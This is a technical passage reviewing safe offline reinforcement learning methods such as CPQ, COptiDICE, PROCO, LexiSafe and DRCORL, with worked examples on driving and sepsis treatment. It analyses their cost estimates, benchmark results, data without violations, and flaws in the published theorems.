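A policy trained without a useful signal can still be unsafe. In 2023, CPQ scored a reward of −0.22 and a cost of 1.28 on DroneCircle, and a reward of 0.02 and a cost of 2.29 on CarCircle1. It exceeded the cost limit on both tasks without earning meaningful reward.

Liu and colleagues attribute the results to errors in the cost critic, but they infer this from the scores and do not compare predicted with measured costs. Yang and colleagues suggest that CPQ's penalty distorts its value estimates and that COptiDICE estimates its weights inaccurately, but they do not test either explanation. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* attributes poor results to an incorrectly adjusted multiplier, which can't explain CPQ's results because CPQ has no multiplier.

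In the reckless case, CPQ did more than copy the unsafe part of the data. The costliest trajectory in the CarButton1 data has a cost of 250. A policy with that cost at all three budgets would have an average cost score of 7.3, but CPQ's was 9.66, so at least one of its policies was costlier on average than any recorded trajectory. The same is true for CarButton2, and for CarButton1 in the rerun, where CPQ's average was 8.26. The penalty should prevent such behaviour. One possible explanation is that the penalty applies only in recorded states, and the car left them.

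The cause of CPQ's inert behavior in MetaDrive is less clear. Its near-zero cost and negative reward are consistent with a filter that rejects almost every action. But BEAR-Lagrangian, which has no such filter, was nearly as inert there, with an average reward of 0.02 and cost of 0.39 in 2023, and 0.01 and 0.14 in the rerun. BCQ-Lagrangian, whose actions stay close to recorded ones, earned 0.54 at a cost of 2.05 in 2023. Perhaps policies that choose actions more freely leave the recorded roads within a few steps. CPQ's average cost of 0.06 amounts to about one unit of cost per episode, so if driving off the road ends the episode, a car that does so at once could score much like one that hardly moves. Episode lengths would show whether CPQ's car left the road or hardly moved.

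Critics also cannot fully explain why some policies are unsafe. Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym have almost identical circle tasks, yet many methods stay safe only in the Bullet version. BC-Safe, which has no critic, had a cost of 0.84 on Bullet's CarCircle but 1.38 and 3.38 on the two Safety Gymnasium versions. Liu and colleagues point to Safety Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps, but they did not vary either one separately.

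### Less data and false labels

Liu and colleagues also changed the datasets to see which methods depend on them most. Most methods had lower costs when trained on a larger share of the trajectories. CPQ and BCQ-Lagrangian were noticeably sensitive to the amount of data. The Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes the desired reward and cost as inputs, still performed well with sparse data. CPQ's score on the full dataset may therefore not carry over to a smaller log of the same behaviour.

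In another experiment, they relabelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. This imitates recording errors, or dangerous behaviour that went well by luck. CPQ did much worse on the Safety Gymnasium tasks, with lower reward and higher cost in the simulator. Its familiarity test doesn't catch the relabelled actions because they are in the data, so the critics learn low cost estimates and high reward estimates for them.

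Even without relabelling, some trajectories are safe by luck. In the goal, button and push tasks, a random layout sometimes leaves a clear path to the goal, so a careless policy can produce a trajectory with high reward and no cost. BC-Safe keeps such trajectories because it filters by outcome.

A third test removed the higher-reward half of the low-cost trajectories, so the remaining high-reward trajectories were mostly high-cost. On the Bullet tasks, this usually led to policies with higher reward and higher cost. Removing the higher-reward half of the high-cost trajectories instead tended to lower the cost. Results therefore depend on the mix of trajectories in the dataset as well as the algorithm, and two methods are comparable only if they trained on the same trajectories.

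### Finding the fault

A useful evaluation compares the method with both BC-Safe and plain behaviour cloning on all the data, using the same budgets and seeds. If BC-Safe also fails, the problem may lie in the data or the imitation. If the method's scores match those of plain cloning, its constraint probably has no effect. The evaluation should report reward and unnormalised cost separately for every budget and seed. A method that works should have a lower cost under a tighter budget, at least where the looser budget already restricted the policy.

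The next step is to compare the policy's predicted cost with its measured cost. For a method with a cost critic, the prediction is the average of $Q_c(s_0,a)$ over starting states and the policy's own actions. For COptiDICE, it is the reweighted cost divided by $1-\gamma$. The measured cost is the average of $\sum_t\gamma^tc_t$ over test episodes, using the same starting states and discount factor. A prediction within the budget is not enough on its own, because CPQ selects actions for their low cost estimates, so the prediction's accuracy can only be judged by comparing it with the measured cost.

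For CPQ, another useful check is the fraction of recorded actions that the filter rejects because $Q_c(s,a)$ exceeds the budget. This needs no simulator, and the log also contains the cost that followed each action, which gives a rough standard of comparison. Suppose that cost exceeds the budget for 12% of the records. A rejection rate of about 15% is then plausible. If the rate is 90%, the penalty has spread to actions in the log, and if it is 1%, the critic is missing high costs that the log records.

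The two shares needn't agree exactly, because the recorded cost depends on what the drivers did next, while the critic predicts the cost if the new policy took over. Rare collisions also make single records hard to compare with the critic's predictions. If a manoeuvre has a 10% chance of a collision with a cost of 100, its expected cost is 10, but about nine in ten records show no cost. Averaging over groups of similar states makes the comparison more reliable.

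| Finding | Likely fault | What to look at next |
|---|---|---|
| Measured cost far above predicted cost | The estimate is too low for the policy's own behaviour | Whether the policy visits states that the data lack |
| Similar cost at every budget, including budgets it exceeds | The constraint hardly affects training | The multiplier and the spread of the weights |
| Almost no reward, and the filter rejects most recorded actions | Raised estimates have reached familiar actions | The familiarity threshold $d$ and the penalty weight |
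| Almost no reward, but the filter accepts most recorded actions | The problem lies outside the filter | Episode lengths and the reward critic |
| One seed far worse than the others | Training is unstable | More seeds, and each seed's learning curve |

### Simulated tasks and few seeds

All the DSRL data come from the same simulators used for testing, so the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic rules stay the same between the log and the test. The data also cover unsafe behaviour far better than a log from careful drivers would. In MetaDrive, you can't tell from the total cost how much came from collisions and how much from speeding.

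Three seeds provide little evidence about how often training fails. If all three runs stay within budget, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level, because $(1-0.63)^3\approx0.05$. With five seeds, the upper limit is 45%. Twenty test episodes are also too few to detect rare accidents reliably. A policy that crashes in one episode in a hundred has an 82% chance of completing all twenty without a crash.

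## Training when the data contain few or no violations

CPQ and COptiDICE both depend on recorded violations. Xu and colleagues assume that the log includes some unsafe attempts, such as high-speed collisions, and in November 2026 Keswani and colleagues still assume both safe and unsafe trajectories. A log from careful drivers may contain no violations, in which case a low cost estimate means only that no cost was recorded.

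### What the estimators return

If every recorded cost is zero, the Bellman target for the cost critic is just the discounted prediction for the next step, and a critic that predicts zero everywhere fits the data perfectly. Only CPQ's penalty is left. In the earlier formula for the raised estimates, the true cost drops out:

$$\hat Q_c=\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\,\frac{\nu}{\pi_\beta}.$$

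A conservative cost critic raises its estimates according to how rare the policy's actions are in the data, not whether they do harm. With a cost budget of 8, automatic tuning raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions to about 12 on average. *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deliberately treats sparse data as a sign that hazards may be more common than the estimates suggest.

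Even the novelty test can fail if the budget is zero, a natural choice when the data contain no violations. The tuning aims for 1.5 times the budget, which is then also zero, so the penalty does not push the estimated costs of novel actions above zero. Small errors in the cost critic then determine which actions pass the filter. Anyone using CPQ with a zero budget should set a positive target by hand.

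COptiDICE has the opposite problem, because its upper bound on cost disappears. With $c=0$, setting $\chi=0$ in Lee and colleagues' loss gives

$$\ell(\tau,0)=\tau\log\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[e^0]+\tau\epsilon=\tau\epsilon,$$

which shrinks to zero with $\tau$. The minimum is therefore at most zero for every policy. With any positive budget, the multiplier $\lambda$ falls to zero, and only the divergence penalty still restrains the policy. Suppose 1% of the records show tailgating that happened to end well, with an advantage of 0.5. With $\alpha=0.1$ and the quadratic $f$, each of these records gets a weight of 6, so the policy tailgates about six times as often as the drivers did.

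The bound of zero is also statistically wrong. Twenty tailgating trips without a crash are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a crash probability of up to 14% per trip. If each crash has a cost of 100, the expected cost per trip could be as high as about 14, well over a budget of 8.

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested CPQ and COptiDICE on 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks after removing all the unsafe data. They divided episode costs by 10, so a score above 1 is a violation. CPQ averaged 17.6 and COptiDICE averaged 3.4, and each stayed within the limit on only one task. CPQ was therefore unsafe rather than overly conservative. A likely reason is that Xue and colleagues gave the methods that constrain average cost a limit of zero.

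Plain behaviour cloning had an average cost of 4.4 and exceeded the limit on every task, although it was trained only on safe data. One reason, according to *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), is that a policy fitted to safe data can still assign some probability to behaviour outside that data.

### Three actions

Suppose the car is behind a slow lorry and can do three things. The drivers in the log always stayed behind it. The budget is 8, and the unpenalised critic extrapolates its zeros to the other two actions:

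| Action | In the log | Reward | True cost | Estimate without penalty | Estimate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | often | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overtake in the next lane | never | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Pass on the hard shoulder | never | 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Without a penalty, the policy passes on the hard shoulder, the only unsafe choice. A blanket penalty on unfamiliar actions makes it stay behind, which earns 1 unit less than overtaking, the best safe action. No familiarity threshold or penalty weight reliably makes the policy overtake, because nothing in the log distinguishes overtaking from passing on the hard shoulder.

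A few labelled violations could help a cost critic distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. If another fleet supplies twenty records of cars hitting the barrier on the hard shoulder, the critic can learn a high cost there and keep its estimate for overtaking near zero. This works only if the recorded state includes the car's position across the road. It also covers only the kind of danger that the labels show, so removing the penalty on actions missing from the data would leave other dangerous actions, such as overtaking into oncoming traffic, with an estimated cost of zero.

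*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns a cost function from a small set of trajectories labelled as bad and a large unlabelled set, without per-step costs. It draws groups of $K$ trajectories from each set and trains the cost function to give the bad group a higher average total cost than the unlabelled group. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories is good, an unlabelled group contains at least one good trajectory with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $K=32$, this probability is about 97%. *SafeMIL* then trains a policy by behaviour cloning on the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high learned cost.

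The comparison assumes that all bad trajectories cost about the same. If the labelled ones cost 60 each, an unlabelled group with one trajectory at 10 and three at 200 has a higher average, about 150, so training pushes the cost function in the wrong direction. Burnwal and colleagues report a median safety score on benchmark tasks 3.7 times better than the best competing method's. *OSIL* (2026) likewise infers safety from a limited number of bad trajectories. A method that clones recorded trajectories can remove bad behaviour from the log, but it can't learn that overtaking is safe.

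### Safe states with no way out

Recorded costs can also understate the danger of states in the data. Suppose a test car approaches a dummy lorry at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. When the car is 15 metres away, staff pull the dummy aside and end the run. The last recorded state has a cost of zero because there was no collision. If the staff had not intervened, the car would have hit the dummy within a second, at about 13 metres per second even under full braking.

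Xue and colleagues call such states safe but infeasible because they satisfy the constraint now, but no policy can keep satisfying it. CPQ's familiarity test does not protect against them here, because the log contains both the approach and the speed. Cloning also fails, because it copies the approach and nobody pulls the lorry aside in deployment.

To detect these states, Xue and colleagues use a value that tracks the worst moment of the future instead of the sum of costs. Let $h(s)$ be 1 in an unsafe state and −1 otherwise. The update is

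$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big\{h(s),\,\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\big\}.$$

If every action in a state has a positive value, the state is classed as one from which a violation is unavoidable. When a violation is unavoidable and at most $t$ steps away, the value is at least $-1+2\gamma^t$. The car at 15 metres is ten steps from impact, so its value is about 0.81 with $\gamma=0.99$. With $\gamma=0.9$ the value would be −0.30, and the state would be wrongly classed as safe. In a log without violations, $h$ is −1 in every record, so every value is also −1, whatever the discount factor.

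### Turning recorded stops into costs

If the log records that somebody stopped the run, that record labels the trajectory as unsafe, even when the data don't otherwise show the violation. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) use this label in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*. They cut each unsafe trajectory at its first unsafe step and give it a total cost of 1, while every other trajectory gets 0. They train a recurrent network to predict this total from the trajectory so far. The cost of each step is the change in the prediction, with a correction at the last step so that the costs add up to the label.

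For example, if the predictions over four steps before a stop are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the step costs are 0.1, 0, 0.4 and 0.5, where the last includes a correction of 0.1. These costs give the cost critic a signal before the stop. If a driver brakes in time and the predictions are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the costs are 0.1, 0.4 and −0.5. The negative cost rewards the recovery, but it also violates the assumption of non-negative costs on which CPQ's guarantee depends. Gelo and colleagues train the policy with BCQ-Lagrangian and say that an unmodified CPQ could replace it.

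Redistributing the costs provably leaves every policy's expected total cost unchanged, however bad the network's predictions are. The proof adds up costs without discounting, although the paper's decision process has a discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of 1 at step 100 counts as 0.37, but the same cost spread evenly over steps 51 to 100 counts as 0.47. Redistribution therefore makes a discounted budget stricter, and the threshold needs adjusting.

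Gelo and colleagues tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm avoiding a spherical hazard. Each dataset had 5,000 episodes, originally from policies that ignored safety. Redistribution cut violation rates roughly fivefold without a statistically significant loss of reward. It was also more robust than the unprocessed labels or a hazard classifier when they shifted the stops by up to 15 steps or flipped a fifth of the labels. For each setting, they trained three policies and evaluated only the one with the fewest violations, which makes every method look safer than it typically is.

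The stops add information about which trips were becoming unsafe. If operators stop harmless trips, the method learns to avoid whatever preceded those stops. It also learns associations rather than causes, as Gelo and colleagues acknowledge. If most stops happened in rain, for example, the method may assign part of the cost to rain instead of to following too closely. If the log contains no stops, every label and every total is zero.

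### Writing a cost function and simulating violations

Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, is for logs without usable labels. It requires a written description of the constraint and, optionally, up to 100 unsafe transitions. A language model, instructed to be somewhat stricter than the description, turns it into a short program that classifies a state as safe or unsafe. The program must then flag all of the unsafe transitions and between 10% and 30% of the safe records. If it fails, the language model gets the result and tries again, up to ten times.

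In one task, a robot has to stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards. The first program used that distance and flagged 2% of the safe records. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, and the third used 0.45 metres. For a walking robot with a speed limit, the first program missed two of the 100 unsafe transitions, because speed is recorded at the end of a step and can differ from the speed during it. The language model widened the margin to 15%.

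The 10% to 30% range is a rule of thumb. If the drivers in the log always stayed far from hazards, a correct program might flag none of them, and checking it against this range would push it toward false alarms.

PROCO also trains seven networks on the safe records to predict the next state, and keeps the five most accurate. It starts from recorded states, adds noise to the policy's actions, simulates what follows and keeps only the simulations that end in a violation. A simulated step counts as unsafe if any of the five predicted states is unsafe, and the update for $Q_h$ uses the worst of the five. The reward critic and the policy learn only from real records, so errors in the simulated data don't enter the reward estimates.

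By default, each simulation lasts a single step. In the lorry example, one step takes the car from 15 metres to about 13, so a program that flags only contact would find no violation. A program that flags fast approaches within 14 metres would mark the simulated state as unsafe, and the update would carry this back through the recorded approach. The program's safety margin therefore has to be wide enough to include a state one step past the end of the recording, before the collision happens.

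Xue and colleagues' first guarantee assumes that every infeasible state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps and that the true next state is always among the five predictions. Under these assumptions, a large enough $\gamma$ gives every infeasible state a positive value. They admit that the second assumption rarely holds and replace it with a bound $\delta$ on the prediction error. The value of an infeasible state that is $t$ steps from a certain violation is then at least

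$$-(1-\gamma^t)+\gamma^t-\gamma^t\,t\,K\delta,$$

where $K$ measures how strongly errors in the state affect the expected violation. With $\gamma=0.99$, $K=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.88 one step ahead but −0.10 ten steps ahead, so the guarantee has gone. This is their argument for short simulations and a strict cost function. The printed theorem measures $\delta$ as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the formula requires the total variation distance, which can be much larger. For two coins that land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.02 and the distance 0.1.

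### How much the added knowledge helps

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to six existing methods and trained each on the safe records from the 17 tasks, using the 100 unsafe transitions only to check the cost function. Three of the methods aim to prevent every violation or adapt easily to that goal. FISOR, mentioned earlier, maximises reward in feasible states and minimises violations elsewhere. LSPC searches for reward among actions that a generative model proposes as safe, and CAPS chooses among the actions of several policies. The other three limit average cost. Each cell gives reward / cost and the number of tasks within the limit:

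| Base method | Alone | With PROCO |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 (0) | 0.14 / 0.60 (15) |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 (1) | 0.11 / 0.69 (12) |
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 (2) | 0.19 / 1.44 (8) |
| CPQ | 0.39 / 17.58 (1) | 0.09 / 4.33 (4) |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.43 / 8.66 (1) | 0.33 / 3.08 (2) |
| COptiDICE | 0.26 / 3.37 (1) | 0.25 / 2.95 (1) |

COptiDICE's results hardly changed, which is consistent with its weak response to the budget in the earlier benchmarks. CPQ's cost fell by three quarters but remained far above the limit.

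The averages by type of task show where the reward went:

| Tasks | FISOR alone | FISOR with PROCO | CAPS with PROCO | LSPC with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons (4) | 0.50 / 20.04 | 0.02 / 1.38 | −0.03 / 1.03 | 0.02 / 2.03 |
| Reaching goals (4) | 0.72 / 10.37 | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.47 |
| Pushing objects (4) | 0.36 / 5.07 | 0.12 / 0.53 | 0.10 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 1.43 |
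| Limiting speed (5) | 0.44 / 8.01 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.39 / 1.74 |

Policies trained with PROCO earned almost no reward on the button tasks. FISOR earned an average reward of 0.50 but severely violated the constraints, so its result doesn't show how much reward a safe policy could have earned. In a separate test, where a four-legged robot had to circle between two boundaries, PROCO had no violations and performed about as well as a version of FISOR trained on many unsafe samples.

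Most of the improvement comes from the cost function. With the cost function alone, FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 to 1.27, and it stayed within the limit on seven tasks. Adding the simulation lowered the cost to 0.60 and raised the number of tasks within the limit to 15. Without the instruction to be strict, the cost was 1.51. Without either check on the program, it was 1.45. This last result is the closest test of training with no violations at all. Longer simulations raised the cost. At five steps it averaged 4.41, with the increase concentrated in the navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict.

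A tenth of the original unsafe data was not enough for FISOR to match PROCO's safety. Its average cost was still about 6.9, compared with about 0.75 for PROCO. Choosing between the two methods meant trading reward against safety only when all the unsafe data were included.

Xue and colleagues also prove that adding PROCO can't make the hazard estimates less safe, because each estimate is either positive or at least as high as it would be without PROCO. But they assume that their regression fits a quantile, which it only approximates, and the proof covers the estimates, not behaviour. On the two-legged walker, for example, PROCO raised LSPC's cost from 0.00 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83.

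If the written description omits a danger, or the recorded state lacks the variable that reveals it, PROCO simulates no violations of that kind, leaving the policy unprotected against it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly assumes that someone has specified which states are unsafe. It uses the data to bound the probability of reaching those states and blocks actions accordingly.

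PROCO doesn't work with camera images, and adding a general image model may not solve this. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) scored simulated driving scenes by their similarity to descriptions of danger. Its agents learned online, but the scores are also relevant offline. On a racing task, no score rose in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision. The share of episodes with very high cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the densest traffic but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the lightest. In the densest traffic, the share of episodes with zero cost and very little reward also rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, so part of the improvement may come from cars that barely drove. Anyone adding a danger signal should therefore use whatever accidents are available to test whether it rises before the harm.

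### Unfamiliar states in medicine

CPQ's penalty applies only to actions in recorded states, but a series of actions that are each common in the data can lead to a state the data don't contain. For example, many patients in the records may have received a certain dose once, but none ten times in a row. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) restricts states and actions together by fitting a compact region around the recorded state-action pairs and assigning a cost of 1 to every pair outside it. The policy trains in a model learned from the records, under a second constraint that limits how often it may leave the region.

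This "guardian" still measures novelty. Information about danger comes from the reward, which rises as a standard score of organ failure falls, and from two clinical limits, which require blood oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

Yan and colleagues used records from 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Without the guardian, the model-based policy almost never agreed with the clinicians. With it, agreement rose to 55%, and estimated mortality was 1.4%, compared with 6.3% for the clinicians' treatment. These mortality figures are projections from the data, not outcomes of patients who received the treatment. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised agreement from 79%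 to 91% but also raised estimated mortality from 4.9% to 5.5%.

The theoretical guarantees are weaker than they appear. The printed condition on the number of records seems to have a misplaced square. For a gap of 0.01 between the theorem's two coverage levels and 95% confidence, it requires only 13 records, while the standard inequality for such frequencies requires about 15,000. The bound on the model's error also weakens quickly as the number of variables grows, and a patient's state here has 13 variables.

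The policy can do little more than repeat current practice if the region is too small, and it relies on predictions based on few patients if the region is too large. If clinicians often gave a harmful treatment, that treatment lies inside the region and the guardian adds no cost for it. The reward and the two clinical limits can still penalize the treatment, but only if the harm affects the organ-failure score, oxygen or urine output.

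## Recovering reward lost to excessive pessimism

A pessimistic method loses reward when its raised cost estimates spread to safe actions. Some newer methods avoid this by training their critics only on recorded actions, which leaves no unfamiliar actions to penalise. Others use a model of the recorded behaviour to keep the policy near the data, make the cost critic depend on the cost budget, or change how training sets the weight on cost.

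### Learning only from recorded actions

Extrapolation error enters the Bellman update through the next action, which the policy proposes and the log may not contain. Implicit Q-learning, a widely used offline algorithm, leaves that action out. It trains a separate network $V(s)$ on the values of the recorded actions in each state, and uses $V(s')$ in the target. To fit $V$, it minimises an asymmetric squared error:

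$$L_\xi(u)=\big|\xi-\mathbf 1(u<0)\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

Actions valued above $V(s)$ get weight $\xi$ and those valued below it get $1-\xi$. The $V(s)$ that minimizes the weighted squared error is called an expectile. At $\xi=0.5$ it is the average, and a larger $\xi$ moves it toward the highest values.

Suppose half the drivers in some state went on to drive cautiously, with an expected cost of 4, and half aggressively, with an expected cost of 20. The expectile of the cost then solves $\xi(20-V)=(1-\xi)(V-4)$:

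| $\xi$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of the state | 8.8 | 12 | 15.2 | 18.4 |

For reward, a $\xi$ above 0.5 moves the estimate toward the better recorded actions, which the final policy will favour. For cost, the same setting moves the estimate toward the costlier actions, which makes it pessimistic. A $\xi$ below 0.5 would suit a policy trained only to avoid cost, but it would understate the cost of one also trained to gain reward. LexiSafe, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses 0.7 for both. The asymmetric weighting applies only across actions, because $Q_c$ still averages over each action's outcomes. If the log contains no violations, every expectile of cost is zero.

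An expectile critic's estimate doesn't depend on the policy, either. In the example, the estimate is 15.2 even for a policy that always drives cautiously and has a cost of 4. With a budget of 8, a filter like CPQ's would reject every action that leads to this state. Expectile critics are therefore better suited to comparing actions than to checking each one against the budget.

LexiSafe compares actions by their cost advantage $A_c=Q_c-V_c$, which in the example is $-11.2$ for cautious driving and $4.8$ for aggressive driving. In its safety phase, it clones the recorded actions with weights $\exp(-\beta_cA_c)$. In its reward phase, it continues training the same network with weights $\exp(\beta_rA_r-\lambda A_c)$, where $\lambda$ preserves what the network learned about safety. The paper's loss for the reward phase lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as printed would make the best actions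 less likely.

Yang and colleagues trained LexiSafe with five random seeds on 12 benchmark tasks, and it stayed within the cost limit on all 12. Its average reward was 0.79 on the five speed-limit tasks and 0.61 on the seven Bullet tasks. BC-Safe earned 0.70 and 0.55, and exceeded the limit on three tasks. LSPC, which trains separate models for safety and reward, also stayed within the limit on every task and earned 0.77 and 0.54. LexiSafe's advantage over LSPC comes mostly from two tasks, BallCircle (0.71 against 0.47) and AntRun (0.65 against 0.44). None of the 12 tasks involves reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing objects, the kinds of tasks on which CPQ had its worst violations.

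A version for several costs handles them in order of priority. In simulated driving, it first reduced crashes, then speeding, and then raised the reward while keeping both costs below their limits. Yang and colleagues also trained implicit Q-learning on a weighted sum of reward and costs, but it did not reach the same safety at any crash weight up to 5,000.

The theorem on cost covers only the policy at the end of the safety phase, and the reward phase then changes that policy. During the reward phase, only $\lambda$ limits any increase in cost, and Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the cost that drives $\lambda$ from a random batch of the dataset. Such a batch reflects the drivers' cost, not the new policy's. If the log has an average cost of 12 and the budget is 8, $\lambda$ keeps rising even after the policy has become safe. The same kind of error made SemiDICE's multiplier useless.

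*C2IQL* keeps its cost estimate closer to the policy by evaluating cost under the same implicit policy as reward. An expectile is a weighted average, so it equals the value of an implicit policy that takes the recorded actions in proportion to their weights. Suppose aggressive driving has a reward of 80 and cautious driving 50. At $\xi=0.7$, the reward estimate is 71, which is the value of driving aggressively 70% of the time, and the cost of that behaviour is 15.2. A separate cost expectile gives the same number here. But if cautious driving had the higher reward, the implicit policy would drive cautiously 70% of the time and have a cost of 8.8, while the separate expectile would still give 15.2. Using one implicit policy for both therefore removes pessimism when the safer behaviour also earns more reward.

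C2IQL also takes the budget as an input and trains a model that converts discounted cost into the undiscounted total. The conversion can't be exact, because a large late cost and a small early one can have the same discounted value. The model relies on when costs usually occurred in the log, so it may be wrong for a policy that incurs them at other times. On the DSRL benchmark, C2IQL earned higher rewards than the methods it was compared with and met the constraints under several thresholds.

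### Leaving unfamiliarity to a model of the drivers

A penalty on unfamiliar actions makes the cost critic do two jobs, since a high estimate may mean either danger or a lack of data. A separate model of the recorded behaviour can take over the second job. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, train a diffusion model to imitate the drivers. For any action, this model also indicates how the action would have to change to become more typical of the data. Their method, DRCORL, uses these directions to pull a simple policy network toward the data while the network learns from the critics. (*Don't Trade Off Safety* is the published version of this work.)

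DRCORL measures closeness with a divergence that favours one common kind of behaviour. If some drivers passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy therefore tends to choose one side instead of steering between the two. After training, only the simple network runs, so choosing an action is much faster than with a diffusion policy.

DRCORL compares the estimated cost with a band around the budget. It follows the gradient that raises reward when the estimate is below the band, follows the gradient that lowers cost when it is above, and combines the two when it is inside. Suppose the gradient that raises reward is $(1,0)$ and the gradient that lowers cost is $(-1,1)$, so following either one alone hurts the other objective. DRCORL removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, which leaves $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$, and takes their average, $(0.25,0.75)$. A small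 enough step in this direction improves both objectives.

The cost critic still contains some pessimism. DRCORL raises its estimates for all actions that the policy proposes, without a familiarity test, and compares an upper estimate from several critics with the budget. If the policy matches the drivers exactly, the earlier formula for CPQ gives the same surcharge of $\alpha/2$ at every step. With $\alpha=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that adds 1 to every estimate, a modest and even margin. The surcharge grows only for actions that the policy takes more often than the drivers did, and the diffusion model discourages those. (The printed loss puts the reward into the cost critic's target, where the cost belongs.)

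Guo, Zheng and colleagues tested DRCORL on four robots with a speed limit and a cost budget of 10. Each cell gives reward / normalised cost:

| Robot | DRCORL | CPQ | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.89 | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 11.41 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 14.70 | 0.61 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 7.84 |
| Walker2d | 0.74 / 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.12 / 2.34 |

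DRCORL was the only method in the comparison to meet the limit on all four robots, and it used the same settings for each. The table does not include BC-Safe. In the scores that Yang and colleagues list, BC-Safe earned more reward than DRCORL on three of the four robots, but under looser limits.

A policy that stays close to the drivers also has a cost close to theirs. DRCORL's theoretical bound limits how far the policy's cost can exceed theirs to a term that grows with the divergence. In the driving example, a divergence of only 0.01 makes that term more than 140,000, which is uninformative because no policy can have a discounted cost above 10,000. Even a perfect bound would only guarantee a cost near the log's average of 12, so meeting the budget depends entirely on the cost critic.

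Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, use the diffusion model itself as the policy. Their method, Safe Diffusion Q-learning, minimises

$$L_d-\eta\,\mathbb E\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,Q_c(s,a)-\kappa)\big],$$

where $L_d$ is the loss for imitating the data and $Q_c$ is the higher of two cost critics' predictions. With a budget of 8, an action with an estimated cost of 7 carries no penalty, one with 12 carries $4\lambda$, and one with 30 carries $22\lambda$. Unlike CPQ's filter, the penalty still distinguishes between a bad action and a worse one when both exceed the budget. It does apply the full budget in every state, as the filter does, so it would penalise a mixture of cautious and dangerous driving whose average is within the limit.

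Safe Diffusion Q-learning stayed within the cost limit on all 12 benchmark tasks, including six navigation tasks. Its average reward was 0.49, against 0.34 for BC-Safe, which exceeded the limit on two tasks. It earned more than BC-Safe on ten tasks and less on AntRun and CarRun. On CarRun it earned 0.73, while BC-Safe earned 0.96 and incurred almost no cost, so the penalty or the imitation still reduced reward there. The paper does not state the cost budgets, the spread between the three seeds or how Kushwaha and colleagues chose the fixed weight $\lambda$, and it has no test without the penalty, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on tuning.

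The method's safety theorem assumes that one of the two critics is never much too low, but estimates that are much too low are the usual problem. The theorem also adds an error term for the difference between starting states and recorded states. If starting states are one record in a thousand and differ from all later states, that term is almost 20,000 in the driving example, twice the highest possible cost.

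### Tying the critic to the budget

Methods with a fixed budget need retraining whenever the budget changes. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the remaining budget an input to the policy and both critics. Its method, CCAC, labels each record with the cost that followed it in the log. If a trip's total cost was 20 and the first half accounted for 5, the midpoint record is labeled 15.

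CCAC uses the term "out-of-distribution" in an unusual sense. Given a cost budget of 8, it applies the term to any state-action pair that leads to a cost above 8, even if the pair appears often in the log. For example, a collision course that a hundred drivers followed counts as out-of-distribution. Actions missing from the log, such as a swerve that nobody tried, get no label. "Over-budget" is a clearer name for the samples that CCAC calls out-of-distribution.

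CCAC trains two models before the critics to find over-budget samples outside the dataset. A variational autoencoder generates new states and actions for a given budget, and a classifier predicts whether each state-action pair would exceed it. The classifier learns from the dataset's labels and from slightly altered copies of the recorded samples. The cost critic then minimises its Bellman error while keeping its average estimate for the over-budget samples at or above a threshold. Guo, Zhou and colleagues suggest setting this threshold above the largest cost in the dataset. Because the autoencoder generates states as well as actions, the penalty also applies to states outside the dataset, unlike CPQ's penalty.

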